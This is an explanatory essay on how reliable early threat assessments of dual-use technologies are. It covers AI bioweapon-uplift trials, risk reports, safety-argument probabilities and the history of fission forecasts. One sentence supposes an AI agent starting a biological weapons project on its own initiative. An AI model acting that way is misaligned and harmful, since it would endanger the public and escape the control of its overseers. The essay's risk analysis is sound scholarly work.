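# How reliable are early threat assessments of emerging dual-use technologies?

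## What an early threat assessment claims and how it can be wrong

A dual-use technology has peaceful uses but can also be used to cause serious harm. Nuclear fission can be used in power stations and in bombs, and the laboratory methods behind vaccines overlap with those a weapons programme would need. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. In 2026 scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though the ones they designed infect bacteria, not people. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US research institute RAND, the speakers called this a warning sign but also hoped that AI tools would bring faster cures.

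Officials, companies and scientists have to judge the danger of emerging dual-use technologies before anyone has much experience of their misuse. That judgement is an early threat assessment. A reassuring assessment concludes that serious harm is impossible, remote or no easier than before. Practical decisions follow from these conclusions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore gave them less strict safeguards, aimed mostly at novices, as WDBO reported in September 2026.

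### The claims inside one sentence

In 2024 RAND published an experiment on whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help people plan a biological attack. RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. That conclusion contains at least four claims, about what the technology can do, who might use it, by when, and how much harm would follow.

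The first question is what the models can do. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers for seven weeks, with each member working up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Eight experts then scored each team's written plan for biological and operational feasibility, so the experiment measured only how much the models helped with planning. Whether a good plan would lead to a working weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing or from a teacher. How much tacit knowledge matters is disputed. A SecureBio and RAND analysis of a 2025 laboratory trial, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, suggests that lacking it was not the only barrier for novices, since the models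 often gave them wrong advice.

The users in the RAND study were imaginary non-state groups: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction and a private military company. Most of the teams that played them combined some knowledge of biology, strategy and language models. The result therefore has little bearing on a state laboratory or on a beginner working alone.

The study tested models from summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far these models were from having the knowledge an attack would require, so nobody could tell from the study whether its reassuring finding would hold for six months or ten years.

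The claim about harm rests on the word "measurably". The study had a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect. How reassuring that is depends on the study's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. Only four teams worked without a language model, against eleven with one, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect, and they wanted more sensitive tests in future.

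Assessors can avoid some of this ambiguity by setting out a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm, by what route, with what resources and on what scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has one threat model for individuals or small groups with limited resources who seek known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, who create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated the first risk "very low but not negligible" and the second low, with substantial uncertainty. Asking only whether its AI models are dangerous, without specifying an actor, would have obscured this difference.

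Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks one threat model into six numbers. In it, a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. The result is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. It rises to 1.0% in a scenario where AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus, also helps attackers plan, and meets no new countermeasures. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) reviewed the estimates, and their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. All of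 these figures have wide ranges. The breakdown is useful even to a reader who trusts none of them, because people who disagree about the total can identify which number they disagree on.

At the other extreme, Vogel writes in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI can be a concern for bioweapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". This may well be right, but the claim includes no actor, date or scale, so it is hard to think of an observation that would show it to be wrong.

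### Impossible, not yet, nothing new, unlikely

Reassurances also differ in strength, and each wording fails in its own way.

The boldest claim an early threat assessment can make is that a technology is impossible, because a single demonstration, by anyone and at any cost, refutes it. Ernest Rutherford famously came close to this claim in 1933, when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

The claim that something cannot be done with present means is more modest. Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning lay beyond the capability frontier of existing models, and Anthropic wrote in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet at the level of capability" to help well-resourced actors make novel weapons. To disprove such a claim, someone would have to succeed with the means available at the time, for instance by getting more out of the same model. If someone succeeds with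 a later model, the claim remains true but is no longer useful. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. This seems to contradict the 2024 study by Mouton and colleagues, but it concerns later models, so both RAND publications could be right.

The claim "no more than existing tools allow" compares what people can do with a new tool to what they could do without it. Mouton and colleagues also made this claim, reporting that the troubling answers they obtained generally mirrored what was already on the internet. A controlled trial contradicts the claim if it finds uplift, meaning that the tool improves people's performance. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had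 only the internet, scored 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the control group's score. All the participants still hit critical failures. On this test, "no more than existing tools allow" was false of Claude Opus 4, but the results were consistent with "not with present means".

The comparison also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, the level that would result if every developer had similar models and practices. Every company could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the absolute risk climbed, because each one's rivals supply the baseline. (Anthropic stated that its own "very low" rating held on both measures.)

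Benchmarks give weaker evidence about uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score AI models, often against human experts. On one set of virology questions with images, Anthropic listed scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for human experts. These scores refute any claim that models lack expert-level book knowledge, but they do not measure what a person could do with the model's help. Anthropic wrote that it found strong test results hard to translate into usefulness over a months-long project.

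Assessments that call an outcome "unlikely" are the hardest to contradict. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus call such an arms race highly unlikely. They argue mainly from intent, saying that states have found biological weapons of little military use, so new science gives them little reason to want more. If an arms race began next year, that would count against their argument without strictly refuting it, because they did not rule one out.

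### Four outcomes

Once later evidence comes in, a reassurance or a warning can turn out right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | Later evidence shows serious harm was within reach | Later evidence shows it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors reassured | False reassurance | Justified reassurance |
| Assessors warned | Justified warning | False alarm |

A laboratory demonstration or an opened archive can show whether an assessment was right, even without a disaster. Archives have revealed both overestimates and underestimates. During the Second World War, Cross and Carus report, the Allies credited Germany with a more advanced biological weapons programme than it had, while Western authorities seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's. Late in the Cold War, US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. Assuming that every threat is somewhat worse than analysts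 think would have improved two of these judgements and worsened the other. Any such list probably under-represents justified reassurances, because nobody holds an inquiry when experts correctly call a catastrophe unlikely and it does not happen.

"Justified" here describes the conclusion, which can be correct even when the argument for it is poor. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low, though the risk could still have been very low. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* endorses Anthropic's view that a recent model is unlikely to replace the rare expertise behind novel weapons, but objects that the decision relies too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts.

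### What harm, or its absence, can prove

Waiting to see whether anything bad happens is an unreliable way to fill in the table, because a lack of attacks may only mean that nobody tried. Cross and Carus reason partly in this way: there has been no known biological attack since the anthrax letters of 2001, which they take as a sign that states, and arguably other groups, have little interest. This is fair evidence about interest but weak evidence about ability. Cross and Carus also stress that intent can shift with a change of government or a new threat, and that covert killings by biological means may have gone undetected. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, list the assumption that what has not happened yet probably won't among the mental habits that new technologies show to be wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological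 Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* applies the same caution to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative, but this does not rule out the risk that one will.

Years without an attack are weak evidence about how likely an attack is. Suppose, using Righetti's two figures, that one assessor puts the yearly chance of an epidemic attack at 0.15% and another at 1.0%. The probability of 25 years without an attack is about 96% if the first is right and about 78% if the second is. Both assessors would expect 25 years without an attack, so that outcome should barely move anyone from one view to the other.

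Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. AI companies, worried about biological misuse, have added filters (classifiers) that block dangerous exchanges. If no attack follows, both the people who dismissed the danger and the people who called for the filters will feel vindicated. Testing who was right would require a case without the filters. Anthropic accidentally created one when the filters did not run for eleven months on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if no misuse occurred there, that would prove little, because about 50,000 people doing paid feedback work are not a good sample of would-be attackers.

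Inferring that a forecast was bad because harm occurred is no safer. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 1% chance of striking this year, one will strike on average, and the forecaster who gave that one a 1% chance made no mistake. A single event is still some evidence, because it is almost seven times as probable if the 1.0% estimate is right as it is if the 0.15% estimate is right. If a disaster occurs after someone put its chance at one in a billion, the most likely explanation is that the estimate was wrong.

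### Scoring a probability

Judging forecasters therefore takes many forecasts. The property to look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen about one time in five. The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Here are the scores of two forecasters on a single question:

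| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 | (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 |
| 20% | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.6400 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.0400 |

Suppose one forecaster always gives an event a 1% chance and another always gives it 20%, with lower scores being better. The 1% forecaster does better by 0.04 on each question where the event doesn't happen but worse by 0.34 when it does, and then needs nine questions without an event to make up the difference. Over a hundred questions with one event, the 1% forecaster averages 0.010 and the 20% forecaster averages 0.046. With twenty events, their averages are 0.196 and 0.160. They score equally when the event happens in 10.5 of every hundred questions.

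The Brier score is less useful for rare catastrophes. Forecasts of 0.15% and 1.0% get almost the same score, 0.997 and 0.980 if the event happens and practically zero for both if it doesn't. Yet in Righetti's model, raising the probability from 0.15% to 1.0% raises expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

### Why assessors change their minds

Assessors seldom wait for a final score before revising an assessment. Their reasons for revising fall into four categories, and more than one can apply at once.

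- A new capability appears. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, as Langan Riekhof and Lin recount, overturned the assumption in US policy circles that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.
- New information about actors comes to light. US intelligence judged in 2002 that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and after the invasion US forces found no evidence of them.
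- The standard of proof changes. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for them, without having shown that the model was dangerous.
- Someone finds an error in the reasoning. In August 2026, after discovering the gap in its filters, Anthropic revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, though still to no higher than "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

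The Claude Opus 4 decision fits two categories, because the model's improved test results led Anthropic to require more proof of safety. The filter error more clearly fits a single category. Anthropic had relied on a protection that was not running for part of its traffic, while the models and the people using them had not changed.

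## Why an argument for safety deserves less confidence than its conclusion states

Readers of Anthropic's February report could not have spotted the gap in its filters, because the company itself did not know about it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much confidence a safety argument deserves when it might contain a hidden mistake. Their test case was the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any assessment that gives a catastrophe a very low probability.

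### The chance that the argument is wrong

An assessor who calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and read the bar as "given". The probability a reader actually wants is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The assessor supplies only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound. The reader also needs P(not A), the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it does.

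Suppose the argument gives one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed. A flaw would not make the disaster certain. It would put the reader back to roughly what they would have believed without the argument. Say that is one in a thousand. The first term is then 0.99 in a million and the second is 10 in a million, so the total is about eleven times the stated figure, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Other values of P(X|not A) give other totals:

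| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Second term, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 101 |

Even if a safety argument concludes that a disaster is impossible, some risk remains because the argument could be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong.

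Ord and colleagues looked for rough comparisons to judge whether a 1% chance of a flaw is reasonable. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Neither figure directly measures how often risk assessments are flawed, but both make a one-in-a-billion chance of error look absurdly low.

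Bigger mistakes come from what the assessor left out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one lithium isotope. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. A collider in New York State had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so that survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

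P(X|not A) is itself a guess. A reader commenting on the blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) objected that both of the new probabilities are nearly impossible to determine. Ord and colleagues agree that they can't be determined precisely, but reply that crude values are enough to change the assessment. In the example above, the second term is larger than the first once P(X|not A) exceeds about one in 10,000. Anyone who accepts the stated one in a million is therefore also guessing that the disaster would be very improbable even if the argument failed.

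This reply seems right, but it shows only that the stated figure needs more support. It doesn't provide a better figure, and people can still disagree about the starting point. Ord and colleagues considered the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. The mechanism for a collider disaster was speculative, but epidemics happen and states have built biological weapons, so a flawed reassurance about those weapons leaves more to worry about.

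The correction matters only for extreme claims. It would hardly change Righetti's estimate of a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic attack. If the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of an attack given a flaw, P(X|not A), would have to be about 15% to double the estimate. The correction also applies to near-certain warnings, because if an argument for a 99.99% chance of doom might be flawed, the true probability is lower.

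A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in 10,000, and the second term in the example falls from 10 in a million to 0.1 in a million. The Large Hadron Collider study took this approach, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1994), in *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?*, recount that a wartime team investigated the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and found this impossible even on extravagant assumptions, and that a more detailed calculation decades later reached the same result. The two calculations shared much of their physics, though, so they were not fully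 independent.

### What a null result is worth

Many reassurances about AI come from experiments that found no effect. How strongly such a null result counts against an effect depends on the probability of getting it if the effect is real, divided by the probability of getting it if there is no effect. The first probability is one minus the study's power. The second is usually 95%, because researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The null result is strong evidence against the effect when this ratio is near zero, and almost no evidence when it is near one.

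If a tool raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 20%, a trial with 265 people in each group has about a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The trial would therefore find no significant difference 10% of the time if the tool has this effect, and 95% of the time if it has none, a ratio of 0.11. After such a result, a reader who had given the effect a 50% probability should lower it to about 10%.

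With only 30 people in each group, the power is about 20%. The ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so the same reader should move from 50% to 46%. It would take about thirteen such null results in a row to match the evidence from the one in the large trial.

Even the large trial has only about 20% power to detect a rise from 10% to 13%, so a null result that nearly rules out a doubling is only weak evidence against this smaller rise, which could still matter if millions of people had the tool. The 2024 null results on AI and biology and the later Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory should be interpreted with this in mind.

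Adding participants does not help if the experiment never creates the conditions for the effect. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion near room temperature, known as cold fusion, but most laboratories that tried to repeat it failed. Google later paid for a new search at several universities. Price (2022) recounts in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the team found no evidence of cold fusion but also could not reach the conditions in which its supporters expect it. The search would probably have found nothing whether or not the effect exists, so the ratio is close to one. A trial of an AI model has the same weakness if its participants barely know how to use the model.

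### Many steps, each of which can fail

Another common argument for safety, which needs no experiment, is that an attack requires many steps to succeed and their probabilities multiply. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance, the chance that all succeed is less than 1%. Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's odds would stay extremely low even if a language model helped with some of the steps. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, similarly argued that nuclear terrorists face a series of independent barriers. Kwok notes that Mueller later drew on Michael Levi's 20-step analysis. If each of 20 steps had a 50% chance, the chance that all succeed would be about one in a million.

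Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability assumes success at all the earlier steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. A 50% chance at each of the last two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, and he won. A candidate who passes four stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought, and NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* criticises Silver for treating the stages as independent.

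The seven-step figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Seven steps at 50%, one attempt | 0.8% |
| 100 independent attempts, at least one success | 54% |
| One retry allowed at each step | 13% |
| Half of attackers pass each step 90% of the time, half 10% | 24% on average |
| A different route with only four steps | 6% |
| Help that raises three of the seven steps to 80% | 3% |
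| Help that raises all seven steps to 80% | 21% |

Some of these changes are more realistic than others. A hundred serious attempts, for example, would be far more than we would expect from history. Retries take time and money and give the authorities more chances to notice. Olvera adds that a failure may only show up several steps later.

Differences in skill are harder to dismiss. In the table, the average chance at each step is still 50%, but the skilled half accounts for nearly all the successes because the same people tend to pass every step. Real attackers would include far fewer experts, but the effect would be in the same direction. Righetti estimates that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates and 0.1% of everyone else. Multiplying population averages would hide the small group most likely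 to succeed.

Attackers can also choose the route with the fewest obstacles. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a population of many weak actors and a few powerful ones, all facing the same chain of steps. When the chain is long, the culprit is likely to be a powerful actor. As the number of necessary steps falls, a weak actor quickly becomes the more likely culprit because there are so many more of them.

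Olvera is right that an attacker's odds of success can stay low even with help from AI. Raising the chance of success at each of three steps from 50% to 80% still leaves a 97% chance of overall failure. But it quadruples the chance of overall success, and that increase is what matters to a society facing many possible attackers. In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises less, about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the people most likely to try are specialists, who could often do it already.

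The chain argument is strongest when one step is very hard and has no substitute. Because the chances multiply, if that step has a 1% chance of success, perfect help with every other step cannot raise the total above 1%. As Montague (2023) points out, Sandberg and Nelson accepted that a single step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about weak actors. The argument is also strong when attempts are few and a failure ends the attempt, for instance through arrest. Mueller's case about nuclear terrorism has some of these features, since the attackers need highly enriched uranium and must keep a long project secret.

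A safety argument can also depend on every one of its steps being true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to be true. If the components are independent, as the paper assumes, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues thought this level very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

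### Who gains from reassurance and who gains from alarm

Assessors' careers and funding can bias their judgement in either direction. Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that scientists don't take strange-sounding dangers seriously because they fear for their reputations. His example is cold fusion, which became so disreputable after 1989 that even showing an open mind about it could damage a career. A scientist at a US Navy laboratory said that others had considered the subject "a career ender". Price calls this a reputation trap and worries that the first person to notice a new route to catastrophe could fall into one. Science usually accepts good ideas eventually, but if a warning takes thirty years to become respectable, it may be too late to act on it.

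If Price is right, a lack of expert warnings is weak evidence of safety, because experts who see a danger but keep quiet look the same as experts who see none.

Cold fusion is an awkward example, however, because nobody has shown that the sceptics were wrong. Price bet that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years, and lost in 2019, when three physicists ruled that neither had. Price answers that dismissing the idea was reckless even if the sceptics were right, just as reckless driving is blameworthy even when nobody gets hurt. That is a fair point about whether to investigate, but it does not show that fear of ridicule has ever stopped anyone from giving a correct warning.

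The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a better example of a correct warning that failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts how engineers argued for hours against launching in freezing weather, until managers at their company overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. But the engineers who opposed the launch did speak up, and the pressure on them came from a customer with a launch schedule rather than from scientific taboo.

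The opposing case is that people benefit from raising alarm. In a 2006 book, Mueller accused politicians and a "terrorism industry" of inflating threats. Jonathan Schell's warning about nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*, became a best-seller in the 1980s, according to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines about chatbots and bioweapons that, they observed, suggest any malicious person could now make a sophisticated weapon. Warnings can also gain authority through repetition. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* traces the idea of dangerous garage biologists from a 2003 article to a respected weapons expert, whose most popular paper on the subject had 96 citations by 2014.

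These examples show that alarm attracts attention, but not that assessors exaggerate to get it. Editors, rather than assessors, write headlines, and a frightening book may sell well because the danger is real. The evidence about financial motives is even weaker. *Nature*'s editors, whom Price criticises, wrote that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. They may be right, but a company that declares its own model dangerous may also have to pay for safeguards and delay a release. An outsider cannot easily tell which incentive is stronger. Pressures may also differ between assessors, such as a biologist who fears ridicule and a charity that raises money to prevent pandemics.

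Price proposes demanding more proof from anyone who dismisses a catastrophic risk, because wrongly dismissing one does so much more harm than a false alarm. Emergency rooms follow the same rule when they treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients. The rule is sensible for deciding when to act, but it does not make the danger more probable. If an assessor raises an estimate to be on the safe side and an official then adds a safety margin, they have counted the same caution twice. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two teams. One tries to estimate the risk objectively, the other tries to show that the danger is real, and each then criticises the other's work.

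## Nuclear fission: what physicists and officials expected, 1933 to 1949

For the first four decades of the twentieth century, physicists argued about whether anyone would ever release the energy stored in atoms. Many published their reasons, so we can now see which reasons failed. The turning point was the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. In fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle) splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium, releasing energy and usually more neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction. In July 1945, the United States tested a bomb that used such a reaction. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it.

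### Moonshine

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives his exact words, which are more careful than the usual summary.

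He had good grounds. A year earlier, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the accelerator put about six million times as much energy into the protons as the splits released.

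Rutherford's claim was about the means available at the time, and it was true. He was less dismissive on other occasions. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find an efficient way to produce them in quantity.

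An Associated Press story on the speech quoted three American scientists who agreed with him and two who did not. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering fundamental principles. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Opinion stayed divided over the next few years. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted in 1935 that scientists would learn to cause explosive nuclear transformations, while Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote practical nuclear energy seemed.

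Most people on both sides were thinking about the wrong process. The optimists mainly hoped to make known reactions more efficient, and hardly anyone believed that a nucleus could break into large pieces. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested this in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). That same year, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium but thought they had made new, heavier elements.

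Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that year. While walking in London, Szilard realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for patents in 1934 and later assigned the chain reaction idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, so he tried beryllium and then indium. After ruling out indium, he asked the Admiralty in the last days of 1938 to withdraw his patent. A month later he read about fission and cabled London to ignore his letter. Szilard had been the most persistent believer in chain reactions, and he was turning to other work when this new capability changed his assessment.

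### A remote possibility

Once physicists knew about fission, they easily came up with the idea of a chain reaction. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before 1939, but Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of hearing about the discovery. Oppenheimer first gave a colleague a mistaken proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals from fission on an oscilloscope, changed his mind, and was soon talking about bombs.

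Fermi was more doubtful. In early 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and he answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret. When asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough spare neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Experiments in New York and Paris that spring found two or more neutrons per fission, which was enough in principle. By March the first of this evidence had helped Szilard and Edward Teller persuade Fermi to delay publication. Here too, new evidence of what was possible drove the change. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

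Ten per cent may have been a reasonable estimate at the time, but Fermi's wording was a failure because a listener who heard only "remote" could easily have understood it to mean one in a thousand.

Badash and colleagues used letters, notebooks, newspapers and later recollections, mostly American, to find out what other scientists thought in 1939. The recollections are the weaker evidence. Decades later, Philip Morrison, then a graduate student at Berkeley, summed up his first reaction as "Bombs", while his classmate Robert Wilson remembered thinking of an energy machine. Documents from the time also show widely differing views. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. In London, George Thomson thought a nuclear power source had an even chance and a bomb a much smaller one, but that even a slim chance needed investigating. The British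 government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, felt that nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, got his friend Winston Churchill to give the Air Ministry the same advice.

Bohr accepted the physics, telling an American audience in April that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could destroy a laboratory and its surroundings for miles. But he told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could separate enough of it without "the entire efforts of a country". Many physicists reasoned similarly, and Badash and colleagues conclude that they expected any bomb to be built by the next generation.

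Bohr was nearly right about the effort required, but he wrongly assumed that no country would attempt it. The American project employed about a thousandth of the US population at its peak, by Ord's figures, and spent about 60% of its budget on separating uranium.

### "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen"

In May 1940 *Scientific American* printed a one-page article by J. Harrington, which Anders Sandberg discusses in a blog post, *Don't Worry*. Harrington relied on a French experiment with a large mass of uranium under water, in which a chain reaction started and then died out. The French researchers warned that the reaction might die out only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington passed on the warning but added that most scientists thought the result very likely held in general.

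The negative result did not support general reassurance, because engineers could change the conditions. They could make a reactor possible by slowing the neutrons with a better material than ordinary water, or make a bomb possible by using a form of uranium that fast neutrons also split readily. Sandberg argues that a negative result supports general reassurance only if nobody can change the conditions or if the result extends smoothly beyond them.

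Two physicists had made similar inferences from nature. In a 1922 letter, Rutherford told a friend not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In early 1939 Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The survival of the planet and its uranium deposits is good evidence that ordinary rock does not explode, but it provides very little evidence about purified uranium.

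By the time Harrington's article appeared, Frisch himself had described a way around the obstacle in a secret document that Harrington could not have seen.

### Tons or kilograms

A small lump of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a chain reaction. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The smallest mass that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass. Physicists had generally thought that a bomb would need tons of material. Szilard wrote in March 1939 that it would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, and Einstein gave a similar warning in his letter to President Roosevelt that August.

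Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235. Bohr had suggested in early 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. In about February 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, but had not put any numbers into it (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). When he and Frisch did, they got about 600 grams.

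Frisch and Peierls (1940) also saw that a bomb could rely on fast neutrons. A bomb that used slow ones would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they wrote that earlier arguments "seemed to exclude" a bomb but had overlooked this possibility. They reached their conclusion by finding this error, without doing any new experiment. Anyone with Peierls's paper and Bohr's suggestion could have made the same calculation some months earlier.

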